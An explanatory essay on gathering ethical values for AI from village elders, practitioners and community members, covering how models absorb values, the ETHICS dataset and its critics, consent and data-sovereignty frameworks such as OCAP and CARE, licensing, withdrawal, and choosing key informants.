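# Gathering ethical values for AI from elders and community members: elicitation, representativeness and validation

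## What is collected, from whom, and what it can show

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting the next word. People ask chatbots for moral advice. That advice comes from the text the model learned from and from the examples, ratings and rules its developer added afterwards, often with the help of paid workers. Some researchers and communities gather moral data more deliberately, by asking the members of a particular group, its elders, or people who practise one of its traditions or professions what is right. They then use the replies to train or test models.

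An invented case helps separate the parts of this work. A man from a farming village works in the city, and his family asks him to pay a cousin's school fees. If he pays, he will have to delay his own child's schooling. Should he pay?

### How a model takes in values

A model picks up moral attitudes, along with much else, from the very large body of text it is first trained on. Developers who want to change those attitudes usually combine several tools.

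Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. A training record in that dataset might contain the school-fees story, the answer "he should pay", and a reason. Training makes the model more likely to give that answer to that story and, ideally, similar answers to similar stories. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) compares three kinds of source material: answers to the World Values Survey, Wikipedia articles about a culture, and short everyday situations with the norm that applies to them.

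Preference comparison requires less of people. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A separate model learns to give each answer a score *r*, so that the probability of a rater choosing answer A over answer B is σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). If 60 raters in 100 choose "he should pay", the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength β for departing from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds of "pay" against "don't pay" by e<sup>0.41/β</sup>. With β at 0.1 and even odds at the start, the chatbot advises the man to pay about 98 times in 100, although only 60 raters in 100 chose that answer.

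That arithmetic is idealised, but Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, cite several studies in which preference training did narrow a model's answers towards those of the group that supplied the ratings. They also point out that OpenAI's original paper on the method acknowledged this and described its target as "a specific human reference group". This can happen without anyone mentioning values. The Next Web (2025) published an account of an audit in which researchers sorted the contents of three open preference datasets used by leading US companies under headings such as "duty and accountability".

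A developer can also write a list of principles, which some companies call a constitution, and train the model to judge and revise its own answers against it. A principle for the school-fees case might read "take duties to wider kin as seriously as duties to one's own children". This method is cheap, and the principles are easy to inspect. But the principle doesn't specify what taking these duties "seriously" would require of this man, so the model will interpret it using whatever it learned earlier.

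A test set is a collection of questions with an answer key, which a developer keeps out of training and uses afterwards to measure how often the model's answers match the key. *LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026) provides about 150,000 training instances for Sri Lanka and a separate test set of 1,000. If test items leak into the training data, a high score may show only that the model remembers them. A model can also pick the right option in a test but give quite different advice in conversation, so a good score is weaker evidence about behaviour than it looks.

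### Values, judgements, norms and preferences

Suppose the man refuses, and an interviewer asks his aunt about it. She might make a value statement, a general claim about what matters or how to act, such as "you help your kin before you save". She might make a moral judgement, a verdict on a particular case, such as "he was wrong to refuse". She might state a norm, a rule that a group expects its members to keep and disapproves of them breaking, such as "among us, a man with a wage pays for his father's brother's children". Or she might express a preference, such as "I'd be happier if he put his own child first", which tells the interviewer what she wants but perhaps nothing about what he owes anyone.

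Conventions can also be mistaken for norms. "Most men here do pay" describes what people usually do, not what they must or must not do. Gali, Belay and colleagues (2026) built *AfriNORM*, a test of how well models reason about Yorùbá norms, because earlier cultural tests mostly covered what people do, and a model can answer those questions correctly while missing what people must not do.

An interviewer cannot safely infer one of these from another. The aunt may firmly believe that kin come before savings and still excuse her nephew, because she doesn't count money for a child's schooling as savings. If the dataset contains only her value statement, a model trained on it will probably give answers that condemn him. Preferences are the hardest to interpret, because a rater who picks the answer "he should pay" may agree with it or may have found the other answer rude. The Meaning Alignment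 Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* project started from a similar concern, and used a chatbot to ask Americans which values a model should draw on when it responds, rather than which response they liked.

### Elders, practitioners and members

An elder is a person whom a community recognises as an authority on its knowledge and conduct. Age alone is not enough. A woman of eighty-five who moved to the village late in life and keeps out of its affairs may not be an elder, while a man of fifty who settles its land disputes may well be. A researcher who recruits "adults over 65" is therefore sampling an age group, which is useful for learning how opinion changes with age but is a poor way to learn custom.

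A practitioner, such as a healer, cleric, mediator or nurse, applies a tradition or profession in daily work. A mediator who has heard thirty family quarrels about money from the city will know the exceptions to the rule about school fees, which an elder who states the rule may leave out. A community member is anyone who belongs to the group. Elders and practitioners are usually members too, so a researcher has to decide whether to select people for their standing, experience or membership.

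Most published projects select contributors for their membership in a community, judged by language or residence. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a shared test of everyday cultural knowledge, used native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the region. *Kalahi* (2024), a Filipino test, drew on four native speakers and says it did not assume they were experts.

*Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) examines how models describe communities that straddle a national border. Its protocol at first accepted annotators who either belonged to the community or had training in ethnology. Before the final round, the researchers began to require both, because members often did not know the particular cross-border facts at issue. The finding applies only in part to gathering ethical values from elders, since it concerns facts rather than moral rules, and elders get their standing from their community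 rather than from university training. But it is a reason not to assume that a randomly chosen member can give a reliable account of a tradition.

### Three claims, and twenty interviews

Someone who publishes value data is making a claim about it, often without stating it. The claim may be about opinion, meaning that the data show how judgements are distributed in a defined population. It may be about a tradition, meaning that the data show what the tradition holds, as understood by those who know it well. Or it may be about authorisation, meaning that the community has approved these values, by its own procedures, for a stated use in AI.

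Suppose a researcher interviews twenty elders whom villagers named as the ones to ask. Seventeen say the man must pay the cousin's fees, and three say his own child comes first.

Seventeen of the twenty elders saying he should pay does not show that 85% of the village thinks so. The elders are older than most of the village, and they may depend more than others on money from relatives in the city. If the researcher had drawn the twenty by lottery from all adults, the same result would give the claim some support, but with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 95%. That is precise enough to conclude that a majority thinks he should pay, but not to compare men with women or this village with the next. The result would also depend on who counts as part of the village, since a lottery of resident adults leaves out everyone who, like the man, works in the city.

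The twenty elders are, however, the right people to ask about the claim "Our custom holds that he must pay." If the custom has one answer to the question, and each elder independently reports it correctly with probability 0.8, the majority of twenty will be right more than 99% of the time. Twenty people are therefore enough for this purpose, though they would be a tiny sample for an opinion poll. But the result depends on those assumptions. Elders who all learned from the same teacher, or who discussed the case the night before, do not give independent reports. The three who disagreed may also know of an exception, such as the duty lapsing when the cousin's father has land he could sell, or they may come from a lineage with a different rule. A researcher who records seventeen against three without asking for reasons will miss this.

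Twenty adults chosen by lottery give a rough estimate of opinion but may be useless as evidence of the custom, since many of them have never had to learn it.

The interviews don't support the claim "The village agrees to the use of this rule in a company's chatbot" in either version. Twenty people consented to be interviewed, but whether the village has agreed depends on who is entitled to decide for it and whether they did. In its guidance on language technology, the Endangered Languages Project tells researchers to be very clear about who has authority to approve a project and who may later change or withdraw permission, since a community rarely agrees about everything. Some communities have formal bodies that can consider such questions. UBC Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections* (2025) gives the example of the Cherokee Nation, which convened a task force on AI, data sovereignty and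 cyber security in late 2024.

A written code can be properly authorised and still be bad evidence about the community's opinions and its tradition. For example, a council could approve a code that most young adults reject and that the elders consider a modern compromise.

None of the three claims establishes that the man *ought* to pay. Philosophers separate descriptive ethics, which reports what people believe is right, from normative ethics, which argues about what is right. Interviews provide descriptive evidence, but a model trained on them will generate advice about what users should do. Much of the argument over moral datasets has been about this step from describing moral beliefs to giving moral advice.

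### ETHICS and the items it threw away

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, which set the pattern for later datasets. Its more than 130,000 examples cover justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday moral sense. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, wrote most of the scenarios, often in pairs that differ by a few words. For example, someone who gets too much change from a clerk leaves in one version and returns it in the other. The workers were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain.

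Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear cases, so they filtered examples by agreement. For justice, duty and everyday morality, five other workers relabelled each example, which was kept only if at least four agreed. For character traits, all three labellers had to agree. The longer stories came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and each story needed at least 100 votes, with 95% on one side. The researchers also instructed writers of the short scenarios to avoid divisive topics such as capital punishment.

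If the pool of workers splits 60–40 over the school-fees case, five workers drawn at random will agree at least four to one, and the filter will keep the case, about 42% of the time. The case then has a single label with no record of the other 40%, and about one time in five that label is the minority's. A case on which 95% of workers agree survives about 98% of the time. The filter is therefore good at keeping easy cases, but it removes hard ones less reliably than a four-out-of-five rule suggests, and the hard cases that remain look the same as easy ones in the data.

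These choices have a fair defence. Hendrycks and colleagues built ETHICS mainly as a test, "to measure, but not load" ethical knowledge, and a test needs answers that few people would dispute. Moral pluralism does not excuse a model that cannot tell that kicking a dog is wrong. They also set aside about 1,000 contested stories to test whether models could recognise disagreement, which the models of the day did poorly. To check the labels in one other country, they had ten workers in India relabel each short everyday-morality item in the test set, and the majority matched the existing label 93.9% of the time.

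That last figure is less reassuring than it seems. The Indian workers saw only items already judged uncontroversial in North America and Britain, so the check could reveal little about the questions on which the countries differ most. The remaining 6% is also hard to interpret. The main text presents it as a sign of some disagreement between cultures, while the appendix suggests that idioms and misunderstandings explain much of it.

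Some datasets preserve disagreement. In the same year, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) released *Scruples*, which contains 625,000 judgements on 32,000 real-life anecdotes. They gave each anecdote its distribution of verdicts because they found many situations "naturally divisive". *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) does something similar with 22,451 posts from the Reddit forum, giving each a consensus score from 0.5 (an even split) to 1.0. Recording the school-fees case this way would preserve its 60–40 split.

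### What critics objected to

Critics object to who made the judgements and to what developers did with them. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) notes that no demographic information was collected or reported for the Mechanical Turk annotators of ETHICS and Scruples. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) notes that only US residents annotated Social Chemistry 101, a collection of 292,000 everyday rules of thumb, and that most rules had a single annotator. Without a defined population, there is no claim about opinion to test. Recording who the annotators are lets readers see a skew, though it does not correct it. The annotators of moral language in *MFTCXplain* (2025), for example, leaned liberal, came from richer households than the national average and had more schooling.

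In *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) criticized how collected moral judgments are used. Of the 92 papers they reviewed on morality in language technology, 66.3% did not define their moral terms. Several, including ETHICS, aimed to describe what people think but then used models to judge new situations. Delphi, a model that answered moral questions from the public, drew more vocal criticism on the same grounds. This criticism seems right to me only up to a point, because a test score against crowd labels is still a description. The problem begins when someone presents the model's output as advice.

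*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) still uses ETHICS as a benchmark, together with the Norm Bank, a compilation of about 1.7 million crowd judgements that includes part of ETHICS. It proposes replacing human labels with labels the model produces itself by searching for the most coherent set of answers to moral questions. Training on these labels worked about as well as training on human ones. This result does not make interviews unnecessary, because the benchmarks measure agreement with crowd workers on mostly familiar questions, and the method works only where the model has already learned the concept well. It is least likely to work for something like a village's rule about school fees, which may never have appeared in print. Labels of this sort also could not support any of the three claims by themselves, because they are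 produced without asking anyone in the community.

Participatory projects changed who gets asked. Peter and Devlin compare several of them. One took input from about 1,000 Americans to extend the constitution of the AI company Anthropic, PRISM collected the preferences of 1,500 English speakers, and STELA held group discussions with 44 people. The participants are no longer anonymous workers, and readers can trace individual differences in PRISM. The projects did much less to change who has control. Peter and Devlin class them all as "consultative", meaning that people give input and someone else decides what the model does with it. They report that Anthropic adopted a single principle from the list the American public produced.

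### How much of the data comes from elders

Judging by the published record, very little appears to have been collected from elders. Nine searches in late 2026, seven of research preprints and two of the open web, found no dataset whose moral judgements came mainly from elders. The searches could have missed one if a project used another word for its elders, published in a language the searches didn't cover, or kept its data private at the community's wish.

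The searches did find a great deal of material collected from people other than elders. *ScopeBench* (2026) takes its culture-specific norms from contributors living in each country and requires agreement from a majority of three annotators. Muthugala and colleagues used an online survey and student validators. In *Natural language processing for achieving sustainable development* (2020), interviewers spoke with twelve people of various ages, half of them women, in each of seven Ugandan villages. They used a ranking game with pictures of everyday objects to learn what the villagers valued. These villagers were not chosen for their standing in the community.

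AfriNORM's sample question asks whether Ade, a young man who is sitting down when an elder walks in, must greet first. The answer comes from "local experts", whom Gali and colleagues do not describe further, so it is unclear whether any of them were elders. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the experts' answers on 64 of the 65 questions in English and on 58 in Yorùbá. Those scores measure agreement with the experts, and how far they also measure knowledge of Yorùbá norms depends on who the experts were.

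Other projects work from text or from other models. *CCBENCH* (2026) uses a prompt to extract health norms from written profiles of Māori, Nepali and other cultures. *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) names a southern African ethic of mutual humanity in its title, but another language model generated its dataset, and the paper leaves collecting authentic proverbs for later work. *ProverbEval* (2024) did collect proverbs, from books, websites and volunteers, but removed those that reinforce gender stereotypes or racial inequality. That is defensible in a test of language skill, but it makes the collection incomplete evidence of what a tradition holds.

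When knowledgeable insiders do appear, they tend to check facts. In *Mod-Guide* (2026), a man who moderates an online community and knows local Hindu practice checked a model's explanations of ten posts for accuracy. Elders appear mostly in a neighbouring field, the recording of endangered languages. *Not always about you* (2022) advises technologists in that field to fit their schedules around elders. It also reports that Master Speakers, the fluent speakers who teach the language, want at least shared use of the copyright in all the data, which their descendants will inherit.

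## Obtaining permission and agreeing who controls the data

Before a researcher puts the school-fees case to the village's elders, she has to find out whether the village wants the project. If it does, she and the village have to agree who will hold the recordings, what she may do with them and who can stop the work. These terms are much harder to negotiate after the interviews, because by then she has the recordings and a funder is waiting for a dataset.

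University researchers usually ask each participant to read and sign a consent form, which protects the person who signs it. But an elder who explains that a man with a wage pays for his father's brother's children is describing a rule that belongs to many people. Suppose nineteen of the twenty elders sign, and the twentieth refuses because his lineage doesn't want its customs in a company's product. Leaving out his interview does little to keep those customs out of the product if the other nineteen have described them.

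Data-protection law has a similar gap. It tends to focus on individual privacy and ownership, so it is poorly equipped to protect what a community holds collectively, as Obara (2026) points out in introducing an interview with the Chadian environmental activist Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim. Removing names, the usual remedy for a privacy risk, doesn't help here because the custom is still in the dataset and readers can no longer tell whose it is.

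The researcher needs each person's consent as well as the community's permission, since any elder may decline to talk about a project that the council has approved.

It can be unclear who gives permission on a community's behalf. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes consent assemblies, in which a selected group hears from the organisation that wants the data, deliberates, and decides for everyone affected. The assembly meets again when the technology or the law changes. This could suit people with no common government, such as the users of a website. In a village whose council already decides such matters, a researcher who convened her own assembly would bypass the council.

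### Free, prior and informed consent

A community's permission is usually called free, prior and informed consent. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) applies this standard to land and cultural property, among other things. The declaration is not a treaty, so its legal force depends on what each country has enacted. Ibrahim wants governments to apply the standard along the whole AI supply chain, from mining to the use of finished tools. She also distinguishes consent from consultation. A company that asks a village but will go ahead whatever it answers is only consulting it.

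"Free" means that the village can refuse without losing anything else it needs, such as funding for its clinic. "Prior" means asking before collection starts, and preferably before anyone has promised a funder a dataset. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by Google and the University of Western Australia to improve speech recognition. The team asked Aboriginal scholars to join an advisory committee before it had secured funding.

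"Informed" is the hardest of the three to meet. The villagers need to understand that a chatbot may repeat their rule to strangers in situations nobody has foreseen, and that the company may be unable to remove it later. A signature is weak evidence that they understand this. Hutchinson and colleagues warn of "gratuitous concurrence", the habit some Indigenous Australians have of agreeing with non-Indigenous people even when they haven't fully understood the question.

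Role-play may prepare people to decide about consent better than a leaflet would. At WACANA, a workshop in Jakarta that Diff, a Wikimedia blog, dates to 6–8 November 2026, participants from Indigenous and minority-language communities in Southeast Asia imagined a technology company arriving in their village and offering to preserve their language in return for stories, recordings and photographs. They asked who would control the information, how their communities would benefit, and what would happen if someone shared sacred knowledge without permission. People who can ask such questions can probably give or withhold informed consent.

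### OCAP and CARE

First Nations, one of three groups of Indigenous peoples in Canada alongside Inuit and Métis, developed the principles of ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP) in 1998. BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* traces such standards to the federal government's long history of using data to surveil and exploit Indigenous communities.

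The First Nations Information Governance Centre maintains the principles and explains them in *Understanding OCAP®*. Ownership means that a community collectively owns its information, just as a person owns their personal information. A contract that names the university as owner of the elders' statements therefore violates this principle. Control covers every stage of the research, so the community has a say in the questions as well as in publication. *Ownership, Control*, a short guide to the principles, extends control to the eventual destruction of the data. Access means that the community can obtain information about itself no matter who holds it.

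Possession means physical control of the data, and it is how a community enforces the other three principles: ownership, control and access. The community would keep the recordings on its own server, and the researcher would apply to use them. Participants at a July 2026 gathering at Mila, an AI institute in Montréal, pitched tools that followed this approach and were meant to run locally in the communities they served. Sending the village a copy of the finished dataset gives it access but very little else. The First Nations Information Governance Centre (2014) quotes Bonnie Healy's warning that people cannot pick and choose among the four principles.

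OCAP predates language models, and a builder could follow it for the recordings while keeping sole possession of a model trained on them. The agreement has to specify whether the model also counts as the community's information.

The CARE principles grew out of a 2018 workshop in Botswana and apply internationally. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) presents them as a complement to FAIR, an earlier standard under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet every part of FAIR and still harm the people it describes. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a fully open collection of AI training data can violate a community's authority over that data.

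The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. For the village, collective benefit might mean an archive of recordings that its school can use even if the chatbot fails. Authority to control means that the village sets the rules for its data, including data held by a university. Responsibility requires the researcher to maintain the relationship and help villagers learn to manage data themselves. On ethics, Carroll and colleagues hold that Indigenous peoples themselves must assess benefits, harms and future uses, which a university ethics board cannot do for them.

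CARE is deliberately general. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) describes it as a minimum and tells users to put local rules first where they exist. It also applies CARE to data collected long ago, so researchers can't assume they are free to use an old archive of interviews with elders. The alliance notes interest in using CARE beyond Indigenous contexts, which matters for the invented village because its people may not legally count as Indigenous.

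### What a licence can enforce

Principles bind only those who accept them, so some projects write their terms into a licence. Open licences such as Creative Commons CC BY let anyone reuse the data, including commercially, in return for credit. In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) object that such licences treat all users as equally able to profit, when a foreign company with its own computing power will profit most. They report that an earlier project collected more than 5,000 sentences in a Namibian dialect but could not release them, because no African licence existed that would benefit the people who wrote the sentences.

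Under the Esethu licence, research use is free, as is commercial use by African organisations. Other companies pay fees, which must fund more data in the same language through a local partner, creating paid work for speakers. The first dataset under the licence contains isiXhosa speech from eight people. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvesting fees could expand a dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year. They assume that monthly fees start at 1% of the dataset's original cost and rise by 20% each quarter. A year's fees would then total about 16% of the original cost, enough for less than two more hours at the original price per hour. The projection must therefore depend on much cheaper recording or much faster growth, so a village shouldn't rely on it when planning a budget.

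The Nwulite Obodo licence, or NOODL, also distinguishes between users in developing countries and those elsewhere. *Mafoko* (2025), a collection of South African terminology, adopted it so that contributors would receive credit and later users would give something of value back to them. *Swivuriso* (2025), a South African speech dataset, chose CC BY for openness and acknowledges that this choice exposes the shortcomings of standard licences.

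Licences work better for recordings than for moral rules. Copyright generally protects an elder's wording, not the rule he states, so a company could have someone paraphrase the rule and then ignore the licence. A licence fee also doesn't address knowledge that the community would not share at any price.

### Restricted knowledge

In an exercise called "Share or Protect?", WACANA's participants also considered which traditions anyone could share, which required permission and which should stay private. Their answers varied, and a tradition that one community thought suitable for the public might be sacred in another. Researchers therefore can't reuse one community's list of forbidden topics in another.

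Each record could have a field for which of the same three categories applies and who made that decision, whether a person or a body. People and ordinary databases can use this field, but a language model can't reliably enforce it, because training does not tie the restriction to what the model learns. If elders mark a story as one that only initiated men may hear, a builder who trains a public chatbot on it has published it despite the label. Restricted material therefore has to stay out of the training data.

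It is safer still not to record sensitive material. In earlier work with Aboriginal English speakers, two of the researchers in the Google project had used yarning, an unstructured form of conversation and storytelling. Speakers gave accounts of dispossession, trauma and suicide, and those recordings remain closed. For Google's dataset, the researchers switched to prompts on general topics, which an Indigenous-owned company designed. They also planned for Indigenous research assistants to vet every recording and erase unsafe material before anyone else received it. A dataset of ethical values would lose more from avoiding such material than one of speech sounds, since people may explain what they owe each other through stories about loss.

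When elders share a rule but withhold the reason for it, the record can include a note that a reason exists. Otherwise, a later reader may think the rule is arbitrary. The elders should also decide whether to include this note, because sometimes even the existence of a reason is restricted.

*AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge*, by Vaughan and Woolagoodja, describes using AI to work with the recorded knowledge of Sam Woolagoodja, a Wororra lawman and the grandfather of one of the writers. He shared cultural knowledge with anthropologists, linguists and filmmakers for over 40 years, and the resulting records are now held in institutions thousands of kilometres from his community in Western Australia. The team used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to decipher field notebooks and cross-reference genealogies. They then restricted it to a chosen set of published, archival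 and community-approved sources, and found that they could question the material in plain language.

They are now planning a closed system for Wororra people themselves. The community would govern it, and it would use only sources the community had endorsed. If the system looks up passages when someone asks a question, instead of being trained on them, it can check who is asking before it opens a file. That matters because access to some knowledge depends on a person's gender, age or ceremonial authority. But a system built on a commercial chatbot would send those passages through the company's servers unless the contract or the software prevented it.

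Wasikan kisewatisiwin, an Edmonton company whose name means "kind electricity" in Cree, uses elders' judgement in a different way, without publishing what they know. Its founder, Shani Gwin, is Métis and had often been the person in a government office who checked Indigenous content for errors. According to CityNews' *'Create change:' Why these Indigenous entrepreneurs are leaning into AI* (2026), she worked with elders and community members to build and train a model that detects misinformation and racism about Indigenous peoples in written text. The tool can run alongside a company's own AI system or as a writing assistant, and it does not give out traditional teachings.

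This is possible because a detector needs examples of what outsiders get wrong. An elder can mark a sentence as false or demeaning without telling the story that it distorts. The same method would produce a poor adviser on school fees, since examples of insulting descriptions of a custom don't show what the custom requires. As of July 2026, the telecommunications company Telus was due to be the first to test the tool. The case shows that a builder can withhold teachings, but it isn't yet a template for other agreements because CityNews doesn't report how many elders took part or on what terms.

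### Paying and crediting elders

An elder who spends three afternoons explaining the duties of kin is doing expert work, so her pay should be comparable to a consultant's fee rather than the few cents that crowd workers earn for a label. Paying by the hour is better than paying by the record, which rewards elders for splitting one rule into ten. She should keep the money if she later withdraws her words, since losing the fee would give her a reason not to withdraw them. Some communities may want part of the fee to go to a common fund because the knowledge isn't hers alone.

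Universities tend to anonymise participants by default, which can deny an elder recognition she wants. Hutchinson and colleagues list failure to acknowledge Indigenous expertise as a risk of such projects and recommend naming contributors as co-authors. One of their co-authors, Glenys Collard, is Nyungar and led earlier research of this kind. Other elders may prefer that credit go to a lineage, or that no one be named. The choice may also need to change when someone dies. Vaughan and Woolagoodja's article opens with a warning to Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander readers that it names and pictures people who have died.

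Credit and payment don't amount to control. Google funded the speech project and set its goal, and Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that this prevented Indigenous people from having full control. The university's researchers negotiated a clause on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property in the 2023 contract, but it commits the parties only to work together to agree how far Australian protocols should apply. It leaves open what happens if they don't agree.

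### Withdrawal after training

Suppose an elder withdraws his permission a year later. The builder can easily delete his records from her own files, but she can't recall copies that other people have downloaded, and a CC BY licence doesn't let her revoke their rights. Removing the records' effect on the model is even harder, because each record has slightly changed a very large number of the model's internal numbers, and the model has no separate entry for the elder to delete.

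If an elder withdraws his records, the builder might leave them out of the next version and keep the present model in service. She might instead retrain the model without them. Retraining a large model from scratch is far too expensive, but if the elders' records went only into fine-tuning, she can go back to the model as it was before fine-tuning and repeat only that stage, which may take hours for a few thousand records. This is a good reason to keep a community's data out of the first stage of training. She might also use machine unlearning, which applies further training to suppress the records' influence. This takes less computation than retraining from scratch but is difficult to verify, since a model that no longer gives the elder's answer to one question may still give it to another. None of these methods changes copies of the model that the builder has already released for download.

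A consent form that promises participants they "may withdraw at any time" is misleading unless it also says what will happen to the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Indian law requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it, and generally requires fresh consent to train a model on data collected for another purpose. These rules cover personal data, which would include an elder's recorded voice but probably not the custom he describes.

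An elder should be able to withdraw their contributions from the chatbot's dataset but keep them in the village archive. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes contributors who would take their data out of AI training if they could, including one who could do so only by withdrawing her work entirely.

Each withdrawal also changes what the remaining data seem to show. If the three elders who put the man's own child first withdrew, a seventeen-to-three split would become a unanimous result. With the community's permission, the builder should publish the number of withdrawals.

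### The objection to outsiders

Karaitiana Taiuru, a New Zealand specialist in Indigenous data sovereignty, questions whether outsiders should be writing Indigenous values into AI frameworks at all. He was criticizing *Incorporating indigenous knowledge systems into AI governance* (Ray and Ray, 2026), which compares the Māori principle of kaitiakitanga (guardianship) with the Navajo philosophy of hózhó (balance and harmony) and builds a framework for governing AI from the two.

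In Mongabay's *In AI race, Indigenous values could guide environmental issues, researchers suggest* (2026), Taiuru argued that engineers and developers from non-Indigenous communities repeat colonial extraction in digital form when they write ethical frameworks on Indigenous data in academic journals. He also objected to comparing the two principles because, in his view, treating them as equivalent removes the particular content of each and leaves a generic category of "Indigenous knowledge".

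Ray and Ray partly address Taiuru's complaint by describing their mechanisms as theoretical until the communities validate, critique or refine them. This concedes that outsiders can't certify the result, but the communities are still correcting a finished draft, and Taiuru's complaint is about who writes it.

Another reply is that staying away has drawbacks. A chatbot will answer questions about Māori or Navajo ethics whether or not anyone Māori or Navajo helped to build it, using whatever it learned from the web. Taiuru accepts much of this. He told Mongabay that Indigenous communities need to take part in governing AI, and he wants them to decide which data AI may use and which it may never use. He concludes that they need control, not just representation. The Māori licences he developed were among the models for Esethu.

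Nicole Horseherder, a Navajo environmental activist, cannot see how knowledge shaped over thousands of years could pass into a technology that is still changing. Control over the data would not remove this doubt. Vaughan and Woolagoodja disagree with her, arguing that Indigenous cultures have always adapted and that an oral culture may be well suited to learning by conversation with a machine. People in a particular village may hold either view, so neither can settle the matter for the whole village.

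The part of Taiuru's objection about merging is easier for a dataset builder to meet than the part about authorship. The builder can keep each community's records separate, in its own terms and under its own name, and refuse to average them into "Indigenous values". But careful labelling doesn't change who chose the questions. The objection about authorship is therefore a reason to work for a project that the community directs, and to accept that some communities will want no project.

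### When the answer is no

*Should AI be used with the Cherokee language?* (Davin, Dornburg and Francis, 2026) reports a survey of 91 people, including elders, Cherokee speakers and learners, at a celebration held by the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina. Opponents of using generative AI to teach the language outnumbered supporters by four to one, or about 73 to 18 if everyone took a side.

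Respondents' most common written concern was the environmental cost of data centres. That spring, members of the tribal council had introduced an ordinance to ban data centres on the Band's land indefinitely, as McKie (2026) reported in *Eastern Cherokee Organization hosts town hall on Data Centers*. Other respondents feared that AI would distort the language or that outside companies would profit from it, and one called using AI rude when human speakers exist. A better contract could address the concern about profit, but not the objection that using AI is rude. One respondent suggested a small model that the tribe would train itself and run on its own servers, which would meet several of the objections.

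The survey is weak evidence of what the whole Band thinks, since it reached people who attended one event and was about language teaching rather than moral data. It also isn't a refusal by the Band. Davin and colleagues say the choice belongs to the community and invite more views. But a company that wanted to collect Cherokee elders' moral judgements would be foolish to ignore the survey. The company couldn't get permission from the Cherokee Nation instead, because that is a separate tribe with its own government.

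The Endangered Languages Project's *ELP Statement on Our Use of AI Tools* bars anyone from training language models on the materials communities have shared through its site, and calls such use "profoundly unethical". Gwin has said she will abandon her own tool if Indigenous communities don't receive it well.

A builder should plan for refusal as an ordinary result of asking permission, and budget so that the project can continue without that community. She shouldn't return every six months with a larger fee. She also shouldn't fill the gap with missionary records or answers from another language model, because either would include the community in the dataset after it had declined.

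Refusals leave gaps in the data, and the gaps are probably not random. Communities with more restricted knowledge, or worse experiences of researchers, seem more likely to refuse. Suppose a researcher approaches ten villages of equal size and four refuse. In the other six, 80% of adults think the man should pay the school fees. Across all ten, the figure could be anywhere from 48% to 88%, depending on what people in the four that refused think. If the refusing villages agree to be counted, the builder should publish how many refused and describe her data as covering six villages, not the region. She can also set the chatbot to tell users that it has no authorised account of a community's values, which is more honest than guessing from material on the web.

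### What the agreement should contain

A written agreement should settle at least these points before the first interview:

- who may decide for the community, by what procedure, and how each participant gives or refuses consent separately;
- which uses and which models the permission covers, with a new decision for any new use;
- who owns and holds the recordings, the training records and any model trained on them, and who may open each;
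- what the builder will leave out, and who marks it;
- what elders and the community receive, including a share of later income, and what they keep if they withdraw;
- how the builder will credit people, and what happens to their names after death;
- what the builder will do to records, copies and models when a person or the whole community withdraws, and by what date;
- how the community will review the finished records, and who settles a dispute.

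## Choosing elders and practitioners

Once the village has agreed to the project, the researcher has to decide whom to interview about the school-fees case. Suppose only 20 of the village's 400 adults know its custom on kin and money well. If she picks 20 adults by lottery, on average only one will know the custom well, and about 35% of the time none will. To learn the custom, she has to seek out the people who know it.

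The agreement should already name the people who can approve the finished records for the village, but they may not know the custom best. A chief who inherited his position at thirty may know less about the duties of kin than his aunt does, so the researcher may need both his approval and her account.

### Key informants

Anthropologists have long relied on key informants, people who know a great deal about their group and are able and willing to explain it. *The Key Informant Technique* (Tremblay, 1957) describes how Tremblay and his colleagues chose informants to help identify the richest and poorest communities in a Nova Scotia county. He explains that they were "selectively sampling specialized knowledge" rather than sampling the population at random.

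Tremblay's ideal informant meets five criteria. Their role in the community regularly exposes them to the relevant information, and they have absorbed it. They are willing to share it and can explain it to an outsider. They also have little personal bias, or at least a bias the researcher knows about. *The benefits and limitations of using key informants* later gave an almost identical list, taken from a 1996 paper by Marshall.

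Role comes first because it is the only one of the five criteria that a researcher can check before meeting anyone. A researcher can find out beforehand who settles land disputes, but not who is candid. Tremblay's team therefore started with a list of 52 positions held by bankers, doctors, municipal councillors, large employers and others. They aimed for the same mix of roles in each of the county's two municipalities, and used the other four criteria to screen people as they met them.

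The team departed from the list a good deal. It interviewed 28 people, who held 41 roles between them. Only 26 of those roles were on the list, and the other 15 included farmers, a priest, a fisherman and a garage owner. The team interviewed just six of the 21 councillors. Short conversations had shown that many people on the list knew too little to justify a long interview, while some informants recommended others who knew more. A list of roles is therefore useful for finding the first candidates, but relying on it alone would be a mistake.

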